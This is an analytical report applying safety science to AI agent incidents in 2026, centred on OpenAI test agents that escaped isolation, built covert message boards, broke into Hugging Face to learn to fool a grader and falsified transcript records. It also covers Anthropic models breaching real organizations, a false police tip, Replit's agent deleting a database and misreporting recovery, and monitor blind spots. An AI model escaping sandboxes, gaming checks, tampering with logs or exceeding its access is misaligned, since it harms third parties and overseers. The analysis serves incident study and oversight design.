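Leveson has dismissed Reason's Swiss cheese model as a relabelled version of a 1930s theory that accidents unfold like falling dominoes. Hopkins, writing for a volume in Reason's honour, replies that the two have different logic. The fall of the first domino is enough to bring down the rest, whereas in Reason's model every barrier must fail for the accident to happen, and no single failure is enough.

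Hopkins is right about the logic but less convincing on Leveson's complaint that the model assumes independent barriers. He concedes that barriers often depend on each other, but says this is not a flaw in the model. Reason's 1998 article does allow for shared causes, but the Swiss cheese diagram does not show them. A manager who only counts the slices would expect two safeguards to fail together 0.01% of the time, when the true figure might be ten times higher.

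The Swiss cheese model is also vague. It grew out of a comparison between latent failures and germs already present in the body, and in 1990 Reason called the terms of that comparison "unacceptably vague". He later accepted that no experiment could refute the model, but said he had never meant it as a scientific model of that kind. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a 2005 survey, Thomas Perneger showed the model's diagram without labels to health professionals who felt comfortable using it. Only half understood that the arrow through the holes led to the risk of an accident, and 30% identified an active error as one of the holes. Larouzee and Le Coze reply that a loose picture helps people in different jobs discuss safety together, which may be true, but a company cannot use such a picture to decide which hole to close.

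Sidney Dekker, a researcher on human error, objects that investigators who know the outcome see causes that nobody could have recognized at the time. Hopkins answers that hindsight biases investigators who are assigning blame but helps those trying to prevent accidents. Hindsight can still mislead prevention, though. An investigator who finds a broad credential behind an accident does not know how many companies with equally broad credentials had no accident, and so cannot tell how much a narrower credential would reduce the risk.

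People can disagree about what caused an accident even in hindsight. Reason wrote in 2000 that the Chernobyl operators violated plant procedures. Kroll and colleagues, drawing on a later history, say that investigators found no departure from procedure and put the accident down to how the reactor's parts interacted. In 1992, expert advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency also shifted much of the blame from the operators to the reactor's design.

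Another difficulty is deciding how far back to trace an accident's causes. Every accident has countless conditions without which it would not have happened, including the injured worker's decision to come in that day. Hopkins would consider only those that somebody can control, but that still leaves many. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), Reason argued that most effective remedies concern the conditions under which people work. Yet he also warned that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards causes remote from the accident, in a passage that Larouzee and Le Coze regard as the first criticism of his model. A sensible place to stop is a decision that a named person can still change, if changing it would prevent other accidents too. The broadband provider's choice of credential meets this test, but the history of its database software probably doesn't.

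### Measuring latent conditions

In 1990 Reason wrote that, to support his theory, researchers would have to find general indicators of a system's health and show that they were connected with accidents across many kinds of system. If people could identify latent conditions only after an accident, he expected his theory to be discredited, like the earlier theory that some workers are accident-prone.

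Tripod Delta was an attempt to build such indicators. Shell, the oil company, funded the work from the late 1980s, and Reason developed it with researchers at Leiden University. Staff answer yes-or-no questions about concrete signs of trouble in their workplace. Their answers produce a score for each of 11 general types of weakness, including design, procedures, training and conflicting goals. Managers can use the scores to decide what to fix first, although a bad score does not predict any particular accident.

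Measures like these are leading indicators, because they can change before any harm occurs. Accident counts are lagging indicators, and they provide little information when accidents are rare. For example, after the broadband provider's 90,000 harmless runs, the true rate of harmful runs could still be as high as about 1 in 30,000, at 95% confidence, if the runs were independent and alike. At 500 tickets a day, that would mean one harmful run every 60 days. The count also doesn't measure how bad a harmful run would be. But the provider could have seen on the first day that its agent could change 900,000 customers' records when each ticket required only one.

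In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) propose several measures for AI agents that write code. They would track how much activity the monitors cover, how long people take to act on an alarm, the number and age of exceptions to the permission rules, and whether the volume of agent-written code is outgrowing the reviewers' capacity. They suggest publishing totals and giving the details to an auditor in confidence, because some of these figures would help an attacker.

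There is some evidence that this kind of information matters. Reason cites a comparison of safe and unsafe companies, matched on other variables, in which how much top managers cared about safety best distinguished the two groups, and the quality of the safety information system came second. But managers who care about safety are also likely to pay for better information, so the comparison does not show that the information itself prevented accidents.

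Leading indicators can reveal a known kind of weakness before an accident does. Companies still need runtime monitors, because an agent can delete the wrong file even at a company with few permission exceptions. The value of the indicators also depends on what managers do with the results. Reason, following the sociologist Ron Westrum, distinguishes between organizations that deny a problem, those that repair it locally and those that reform the system. At the broadband provider, a local repair would narrow the support agent's credential, while a reform would change how the company issues credentials to every agent. Finding out whether such changes reduce harm requires evidence about the controls themselves.

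Teams can also game indicators. A team under pressure to reduce its permission exceptions could broaden the standard permissions until nobody needs an exception, which would improve the indicator but increase the risk.

### Applying safety science to AI in 2026

In a June 2026 study, Carlucci and colleagues analyzed a generic AI company that uses a coding agent internally. They assumed the company already had monitoring, human review and restricted environments for its agents, and looked for ways it could still lose the ability to stop or reverse the agent's changes in time.

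One part of the study examined what leading AI companies publish about their safety arrangements and what the law requires. The published material describes access controls and monitoring in some detail but has much less on who keeps the underlying policies up to date. Four important responsibilities had no named owner, including the authority to pause or restrict an agent. The documents identified who could expand an agent's use before an audit, but not who could reduce it. These are gaps in the public record, and the companies may have filled them internally.

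One study used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to identify ways a correct decision can come too late. A person may see that an agent must be stopped but need others' approval first, or the warning may wait in a queue until the damage is done. Testing the model alone would not reveal either delay.

They also used Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to examine how ordinary variations in work can combine. In one scenario, staff slightly loosen permissions, review rules and alarm thresholds over several months. Each change seems reasonable, but the same pressures cause them all, so the safeguards weaken together, as in the beta-factor calculation. In another, the company upgrades the agent's model but leaves the monitors calibrated to the old one. Reviewers can also gradually come to judge the agent's work against code and tests that the agent wrote earlier.

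These scenarios are hypotheses drawn from public documents, which describe how people are supposed to work and may not match what they do. Language models suggested many of the candidates, and the researchers did not estimate how likely any of them was. FRAM also assumes that nobody is trying to evade the controls, so it would miss an agent that tried to. A company could test the gradual-loosening scenario by checking its own records to see whether exceptions have accumulated and alarm thresholds have loosened.

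Kroll and colleagues (July 2026) identify six recurring problems in past disasters: poor perception of risk, bad incentives, constant rush, suppression of bad news, the belief that safe components make a safe system, and a habit of pushing responsibility onto operators. One of their cases resembles a monitor whose alarm worked: an internal stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates could badly hurt its bond holdings. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and collapsed about two and a half years later.

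Some researchers find the same organizational problems in AI companies, such as treating a good benchmark score as proof that a product is safe. Their cases make it plausible that these problems lead to harm, but cannot show how often, because the researchers chose mostly organizations that had already failed.

Safety researchers warn against assuming that a company can install a safety culture. An official critic who lacks independence or influence gives only the appearance of scrutiny. Allowing people to raise concerns is not enough unless the organization has agreed beforehand that a concern will decide the matter.

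Large internet companies already do something similar to keep their services running. Their leaders agree in advance on how much failure they will accept, an amount called an error budget. A service with a target of 99.9% availability, for example, may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up that time, engineers can hold back new features. Leaders can usually overrule them, but the process is deliberately burdensome and includes a written review. Error budgets work partly because outages hurt the company. Kroll and colleagues argue that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, the commitment has to come from outside, such as through regulation.

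## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could break into computer systems when the agents left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble in late May, on June 27 and on July 5, but each time the work continued or soon resumed. The fullest account is the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26, 2026.

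### What the agents did

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and use flaws in software. OpenAI switched off the safeguards that stop customers from doing such work to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. But the agents could all reach an internal service that supplied software packages. They used it to leave messages for one another, and later exploited flaws in it to get onto the internet.

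OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents that used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, about 700 of which joined the intrusion. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. OpenAI found that the agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

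Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to cheat by producing correct answers without solving the tasks. Their instructions allowed only one way of solving each task, though OpenAI has not published the exact wording (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained any other way. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check transcripts this way, so the intrusion could not have improved the agents' scores.

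### The warnings and the restart

The messages began during training, two months before the intrusion. On May 12, an agent left a note in the package service asking other agents for a file it needed. By May 26, agents had used the service to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI has not published what the team did next.

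The delay may have made the later model worse. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) uses a talk by OpenAI staff to date the start of that model's training to June 11, about two weeks after the team's observation. The message board and the route to the internet were both open while the model trained, so it could practice using them.

On June 26, agents gained administrator control of the package service. The next day, a security monitoring tool raised an alarm about unusual network activity. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

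Agents kept using the service so heavily that it failed late on July 4. After another alarm on July 5, responders found an unauthorized account and other signs of administrator control. OpenAI took the service offline and canceled the agents' credentials. Over the next day it removed the shared credential from new research runs, blocked the known flaw and limited what agents could ask the service to do. It also rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board.

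OpenAI restarted its security tests on July 7. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to the incident did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents got back onto the internet through a flaw that OpenAI did not know about. They had a new message board that afternoon.

The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13, and OpenAI did not notice it. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack itself and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

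At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual use of credentials connected with the package service. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found in the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the breach, and the companies realized that they were probably investigating the same incident.

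### What OpenAI could have seen beforehand

Several conditions contributed to the incident, and most were visible before July 11 to somebody who looked in the right place.

| Condition | Gap | Visible beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Many research runs shared one credential for the package service | Information | Yes, in the design |
| No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks | Information | Yes, in earlier results |
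| The package service had unknown flaws | Information | Not the particular flaws |
| Training sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions | Coverage | Partly, in training traces |
| Reasoning monitors did not run on the test | Coverage | Yes, OpenAI chose where to run them |
| July's leaders did not know what June's responders had found | Response | Partly, by rehearsing a handover |
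| Authority to stop and restart the test was unclear | Response | Yes, by asking who held it |

OpenAI shared the credential so that agents could fetch packages. The credential also let them write to the service, so they could build the first message board without breaking into anything. A monitor reading one run would have seen an agent using a valid credential, but not how many other runs had the same one.

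The agents built a new board two days after the credential was removed. Wijk and colleagues explain that to do this, the agents needed only the minimal access required to install packages, because the service was not designed to keep its users apart. The underlying weakness was therefore that agents meant to be isolated could all write to the same place. A reviewer could have found this before the test, even without knowing about the flaws that let agents escape.

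The unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Per task, agents discussed them about 47 times as often as the others. Some of that difference may arise because agents can stop once they finish a solvable task but keep working on an impossible one. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked.

The test's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, they estimated that this applied to 30% to 40% of the target programs. A trace may include an agent's claim that its task is impossible, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true. OpenAI's earlier results were better evidence, though they did not prove that the 198 tasks were impossible. They were still a good reason to give agents a safe way to stop before tens of thousands of them were launched.

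Training had also strengthened the habit of looking for ways around obstacles. In one run, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI later reviewed millions of runs and found that this kind of probing had increased while it trained the research model. The traces contained the evidence during training, but OpenAI found it using a monitor improved after the incident, so an earlier review might have caught less.

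OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' reasoning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not the evaluations in this incident. Safeguards that block dangerous requests would have prevented OpenAI from measuring the models' full ability, but a monitor that only reads the reasoning and pages a person would have left the agents free to attempt their tasks. The purpose of the test therefore does not fully explain why the monitors did not cover these evaluations.

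OpenAI has not disclosed who had the authority to stop the test on June 27 or who approved the restart. Its remedies include clarifying who may pause work, isolate systems and approve their return, which suggests that the rules staff had in June and July were not clear enough.

### Would the present monitoring have prevented it?

OpenAI claims that its current reasoning monitors, had they been running, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

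A monitor would plausibly have had time to give warning. Agents set up the new message board at 16:01 UTC on July 8 and first extracted private information from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on July 11, about 60 hours later. A monitor could have taken a day and a half to react to the board and still have given a day's notice. The agents also wrote openly about what they were doing. Some noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorized, but carried on.

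OpenAI studied the incident, improved the monitor used in its reviews to recognize the same kinds of behavior, and then ran its reviews on past activity that included the incident. Catching this incident is therefore weak evidence that the monitor would catch a different one. OpenAI also has not explained to what extent the deployed monitor shares those improvements.

OpenAI also gave no false-alarm rate for the monitor. If 20,000 agents took part in a test and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of their runs, responders would receive 200 false alarms. A security test makes false alarms more likely, because agents that follow the rules also reason about breaking into software.

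Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified the record of a command or its result in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its monitors read. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different record, but neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues explained whether they do. The falsified entries the investigators found were small tests, and the agents showed little interest in altering their reasoning, so a monitor that read their reasoning would probably have had enough evidence in this case.

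Even when a page is correct, staff may not stop the test. On June 27, responders investigated a real alarm and found that agents were communicating and moving through the network, but the test continued. A page on July 9 would have given OpenAI another chance to stop it, though staff might have made the same decision.

OpenAI now expects responders to a severe alarm to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule might not have stopped the test on June 27, because a responder who considered the messages strange but harmless could have dismissed the alarm as false. OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviors that require escalation, including unauthorized coordination between agents. In June, such a list might have made more difference than an earlier alarm, because the responder would not have had to guess whether the messages mattered.

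### How far hindsight explains the decisions

Anyone reading the timeline now knows which strange behaviors mattered. Staff in May and June may have seen many others that came to nothing. OpenAI has not published how many, so readers cannot tell how clearly these warnings stood out.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response," and in its summary, published the same day, that they "should have." OpenAI conceded only in the summary that staff ought to have responded earlier.

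The June 27 decision is easier to excuse than the restart. OpenAI mentions evidence of administrator control only in its account of the July 5 investigation, so the June responders may not have found it. By July 7, the company knew that agents taking a security test had seized control of an internal service. That was reason enough to ask what else the agents had done and to watch them more closely after the restart, even if nobody could foresee the attack on Hugging Face.

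Jake Williams, a security practitioner quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), called the failure to add such monitoring "nothing short of negligence." In OpenAI's defense, it had fixed the flaw it knew about, reduced the agents' access and reported the flaw to the software's maker. But these steps all concerned one service, and the agents escaped through another flaw in that same service.

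OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the July intrusion mainly as a security issue, and only later as a result of models using unacceptable strategies on hard tasks. If staff thought about the July 5 compromise in the same way, they would have looked for the vulnerability and fixed it without asking why so many agents were searching for vulnerabilities.

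The published record does not show why the OpenAI staff on call on June 27 let the test continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains essentially no reasoning by OpenAI's employees. The staff may have misjudged the danger, in which case better training would help. If they lacked the authority to stop the test, clearer decision rights would help, and if they followed a rule that told them to continue, a different rule would help.

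### Singh's reading

Ranjit Singh, who researches the oversight of AI agents, thinks that talk of agents "going rogue" obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions it created. In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026), he argues that people in different jobs saw different problems. A researcher reading a transcript could see odd model behavior, a security team could see suspicious use of credentials, and the package service's staff could see an outage. Each problem called for a different response, and none of these people could see what the agents were doing collectively.

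Singh also warns that a company can come to treat fixing a service as reason enough to resume work, which he connects with the normalization of deviance. He proposes that a safety team assess the findings of research and security staff before any restart. The team could demand changes beyond the repaired service or withhold its approval, and the company would have to record the reasons for its decision.

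His account fits July 7 well, because OpenAI's main failure before the restart seems to have been that information did not reach the leaders who needed it. The team in May and the responders in June had each seen the message board, and a review that collected their findings would have told the leaders who did not know about it. Those leaders could hardly have grown used to a warning they had never received, whereas people at NASA had known about the damaged seals for years.

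Singh's explanation fits June 27 less well. The responders that day had already connected the network alarm to the test and the message board, yet the on-call staff still advised continuing. Combining the evidence was not enough without an agreement on what evidence would require stopping the work. Singh's safety team would need such an agreement too, or it could review all the findings and still decide to continue.

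### What the outside investigators could check

The METR and Redwood investigation provides strong evidence about the agents but very little about the staff. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, where they studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI set the review period as June 26 to July 13, but almost everything the researchers saw dated from July 7 or later. They read only one transcript from before the rebuild.

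The researchers agreed to examine which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned remedies, so the researchers did not check the claim about being paged a day earlier or investigate why the test continued on June 27.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These assistants made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The researchers did not catch the assistants lying, but were not confident that they would have. The researchers also could not explain why a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment early on July 12, before Hugging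 Face had locked them out.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators said that, except where noted, nothing removed was important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced how they drafted and edited the report. They stood by their conclusions and praised OpenAI for inviting them back twice to fill gaps in the data.

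Journalists were less impressed, and *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) called the new details about the agents scary and the limits of the investigation terrifying. Singh wants outside evaluators to have more time and the right to examine company decisions, and notes that OpenAI has since promised them access similar to employees'. State officials may learn more. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked it to preserve internal documents. If those documents become public, they could explain the decisions of June 27 and July 7.

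### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first removed the package service from the affected research environment and barred agents in high-risk tests from reaching the internet, directly or through another service. Two separate layers of network controls now protect these tests, one around each agent's environment and one around the wider group of machines. A single flaw should not be enough to let an agent escape, unless it affects both layers.

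OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. By November 18, the monitoring covered every internal use involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. This largely closes the coverage gap inside the company, but it does not show how many alarms are correct.

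OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. Even if responders then used their full 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, the work would pause within an hour. On July 19, pausing the work took more than five hours. At Hugging Face, agents went from running a command on one server to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, so an hour's delay would have left time to intervene. OpenAI is also building tools to halt all tests of a given type at once and to end a test automatically if nobody answers a page.

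OpenAI is also training its agents to report a broken task or stop safely, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. It ran ExploitGym with the instructions and supporting software that it uses in ChatGPT, and found that they could reduce attempts to compromise other systems by a factor of more than 100. The result is preliminary and comes from an evaluation that OpenAI designed after the incident, but it suggests that a safeguard the company already had might have prevented much of the behavior. Researchers measuring a model's full ability may still need to leave such safeguards off.

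OpenAI paused some training of its newest models while it strengthened security, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

The plans for stopping and restarting work were less complete at that point. OpenAI promised to define which behaviors require escalation, which teams must respond, and who may pause a test or approve restarting it. It did not name the people or teams that would have this authority, or describe a drill in which they had used it.

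## Other incidents, surveys and fieldwork

Other AI agents caused harm in 2025 and 2026 under conditions like those behind the Hugging Face incident, such as unintended access and unread logs. It is harder to establish how common these conditions are, because companies choose which incidents to publish and most survey figures come from firms that sell a remedy.

### Four tests that reached the internet

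After OpenAI disclosed its incident on July 21, 2026, Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in three cases among 141,006 runs, a Claude model had broken into a real organization's systems. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case from January.

In each case the model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises. Anthropic says neither company knew the model had access.

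In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name. In at least one run, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

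The other two models looked for new targets after losing the ones they had. An unreleased research model lost its target when the exercise automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. It broke into an unrelated company, then recognized that the company was real and stopped. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to quit, but a second misconfiguration had disabled the quit command. It tried to quit seven more times. It also broke into an outside system and read one person's personal information.

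Before the first run, either company could have found the open connection by testing it, and the broken quit command and 24-hour limit by checking the setup. Once the runs had started, the traces contained plenty of evidence. Opus 4.7 wrote that it had found a real website with 433 real users. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real, then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. This coverage gap lasted about three months for the earliest of the July cases and seven for the January one. The two victims that Anthropic could reach by late July had not noticed anything either.

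In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. In September, after replaying parts of the runs with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had also been at fault, because they had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and had pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic still believes that properly isolated tests would have prevented all four incidents.

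Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of unmodified replays. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference, but a firm note from the operator prohibiting access reduced the rate to zero. When the research model had permission to quit a broken task without penalty, it always quit within four turns of losing its target.

Anthropic suggested in July that a clear statement of which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. The replays make that less certain for Mythos 5. The model stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the scope was the latest message, but only 40% of the time three turns after the reminder, and its run lasted nearly 1,900 actions. However, the replays began when the model was already close to a harmful act, and an instruction at the very start might have kept it from forming the plan.

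### What monitors would have made of the traces

Anthropic also ran its monitors on the traces of the first three incidents it found. These monitors included the second model described earlier, which checks actions in the company's coding product, and an offline monitor, which reads traces after the fact.

| Model in the incident | Actions the coding product's monitor would have blocked | Result from the offline monitor |
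|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Missed it, flagging about 1% of actions |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Caught it, flagging about 50% of actions in the attack |
| Research model | 7% | Caught it, but probably only because the model described the harm |

The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that the internet was a simulation. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. For the research model, removing the reasoning made the monitor less likely to flag the actions, because the remaining record contained nothing it recognized as harmful. A company therefore can't solve the problem by always hiding the reasoning from its monitors or by always showing it.

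Two of Anthropic's other results are less informative than they look. The filters that stop customers from using Claude for cyberattacks would have blocked all three incidents, but they reacted to the instructions for the exercise, so they would have blocked the legitimate test too. Newer monitors that block escapes from a test environment catch the behavior reliably, but this is weak evidence because Anthropic built them after the incidents. The same is true of OpenAI's improved monitor.

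In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a capture-the-flag exercise, as was then its standard practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organizations. Checking for misconfigurations would not have helped, because the institute's settings were working as intended. Someone would have had to question the practice itself, which the institute has since ended.

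According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an internal review found that the company's models had made use of misconfigured environments besides those in Irregular's exercises, though none of these cases compromised an outside system.

### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about the murder and had a form for witnesses. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description.

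A gap in the model's instructions allowed it to submit the form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. Whoever wrote the list could have noticed the omission, since forms are common on the web and the model was working on live pages that nobody had selected.

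The trace contained the text of the tip. But Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not find it until September 28, 72 days later. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7, and then found that their own system had marked it as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable." Most of it was a coverage gap, because nobody had checked the logs for this kind of act, but the last nine days were due to Anthropic's slow response after it found the tip.

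The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic published on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In other cases, models exploited a basic software flaw on a server or reached data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic describes most of the behavior as persistence, in which a model that can't finish a task works around a restriction. That explanation doesn't fit the false tip well, because no restriction blocked the model.

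Anthropic says the cases had minimal effects. It did not name the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing their weaknesses. These are good reasons, but outsiders cannot check the claim without the names. The false tip is an exception, because the police could confirm from their own records that nobody had acted on it.

### Two disputes over blame

Incidents in ordinary commercial work have led to arguments about whether to blame the agent, its user or the access settings. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose product writes and runs software for customers. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told him, wrongly, that the data could not be restored.

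In public posts, Lemkin blamed the agent for ignoring his orders and Replit for having no way to enforce them. Some commentators blamed Lemkin for trusting an experimental tool with data he cared about. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible." The company began separating customers' development databases from their live ones and promised a mode that would let the agent plan without changing anything.

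Replit's remedies suggest that the access settings were at fault. Lemkin's freeze was only a message to the agent, whose credential still allowed it to delete live data. Replit could have seen this in the product's design before any customer lost data. Lemkin's conversation with the agent showed the deletion and the agent's statement that it had panicked. That statement is poor evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

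In February 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing unnamed employees, reported that Amazon's cloud business had a 13-hour interruption in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, fix a problem, and its fix was to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. One employee called such outages small but entirely foreseeable.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error, not AI error." It said that an engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also said that Kiro asks for permission by default and that the interruption was limited to one region and one service, which shows customers their spending. Afterwards, Amazon required a second person to review access to live systems.

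These accounts are compatible, since the broad role made the deletion possible and the agent chose to delete. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but that doesn't show that a person would have chosen to. Amazon would need to know how often agents and engineers with equally broad access take such steps. The role was also the easier cause to find, because someone could have read its permissions before anybody used it. Amazon sells Kiro and has an interest in clearing it of blame, while the newspaper's sources were anonymous. Without the trace, outsiders cannot tell what the agent proposed or whether anybody approved it.

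### Why nobody can give a rate

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 counted 44 incidents. Calculating a rate from such a count also requires the number of runs in which an incident could have happened, and the rate can vary enormously depending on which runs are included.

Anthropic first searched 141,006 runs and found six with break-ins, or about one in 23,500. Its widest search covered roughly 481 million transcripts and found only the seven runs already known, or about one in 69 million. In the UK institute's test, the model overstepped in nine of 43 runs, or more than one in five. The institute also counted milder acts, but the rates differ mainly because the models had different opportunities to attack. Every run in the institute's test had internet access, whereas in the great majority of the 481 million transcripts, the model probably had no chance to attack anybody. The institute's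 figure is more useful to a company that wants to know what an agent might do with excess access, although it describes one model in a hacking exercise with safeguards off.

The count also depends on how hard a company looks. Anthropic's first search relied on AI agents and missed the January incident, which was discovered only when staff were gathering transcripts for METR. A company that has published no incidents may have had none, or may never have searched. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes, according to an Axios report quoted in Parekh (2026), *AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood*. Many of these may be harmless.

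Even a thorough search finds only failures that left evidence. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, observes that the recent incidents left a great deal of evidence in agents' reasoning and logs, and takes this as a sign that current models are still poor at concealment. He may be right, but his sample would not include well-concealed incidents or harmless runs by agents with far too much access.

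Rein also points to a case at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours before anyone ended it. Without those times, readers would know that the monitor had worked but not how long it took to end the run.

Companies control most of what becomes public, and when. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, writes that OpenAI seems to have known for months before disclosing it that its agents had taken over a German-language wiki. Outside reviewers often depend on the company too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions,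 but they could not have found an incident that the report left out.

In hindsight, the earlier conditions also look like clearer warnings than they were. Anthropic found break-ins in only six of the 141,006 runs in which it thought a model might have reached the internet. An open connection did not make an incident likely, but it was still worth closing because checking for one took little effort and the possible harm was large.

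Following one system over time avoids part of the selection problem, because the researcher decides in advance what to examine. Wu (2026) did this in an eight-week study of silent failures in a production agent system. In a silent failure, the work goes wrong without an error or alarm, so the failure rarely becomes a published incident. Such a study can find failures that nobody reported, but eight weeks with one system can't establish a failure rate for others.

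### What companies report about their agents

Surveys can cover companies that have never published an incident. Teleport, which sells access controls, surveyed 205 American security and infrastructure leaders for its *2026 State of AI in Enterprise Infrastructure Security*. 70% said AI systems at their company had more access than a person doing the same job would get, and 43% said AI changed infrastructure without human oversight at least once a month.

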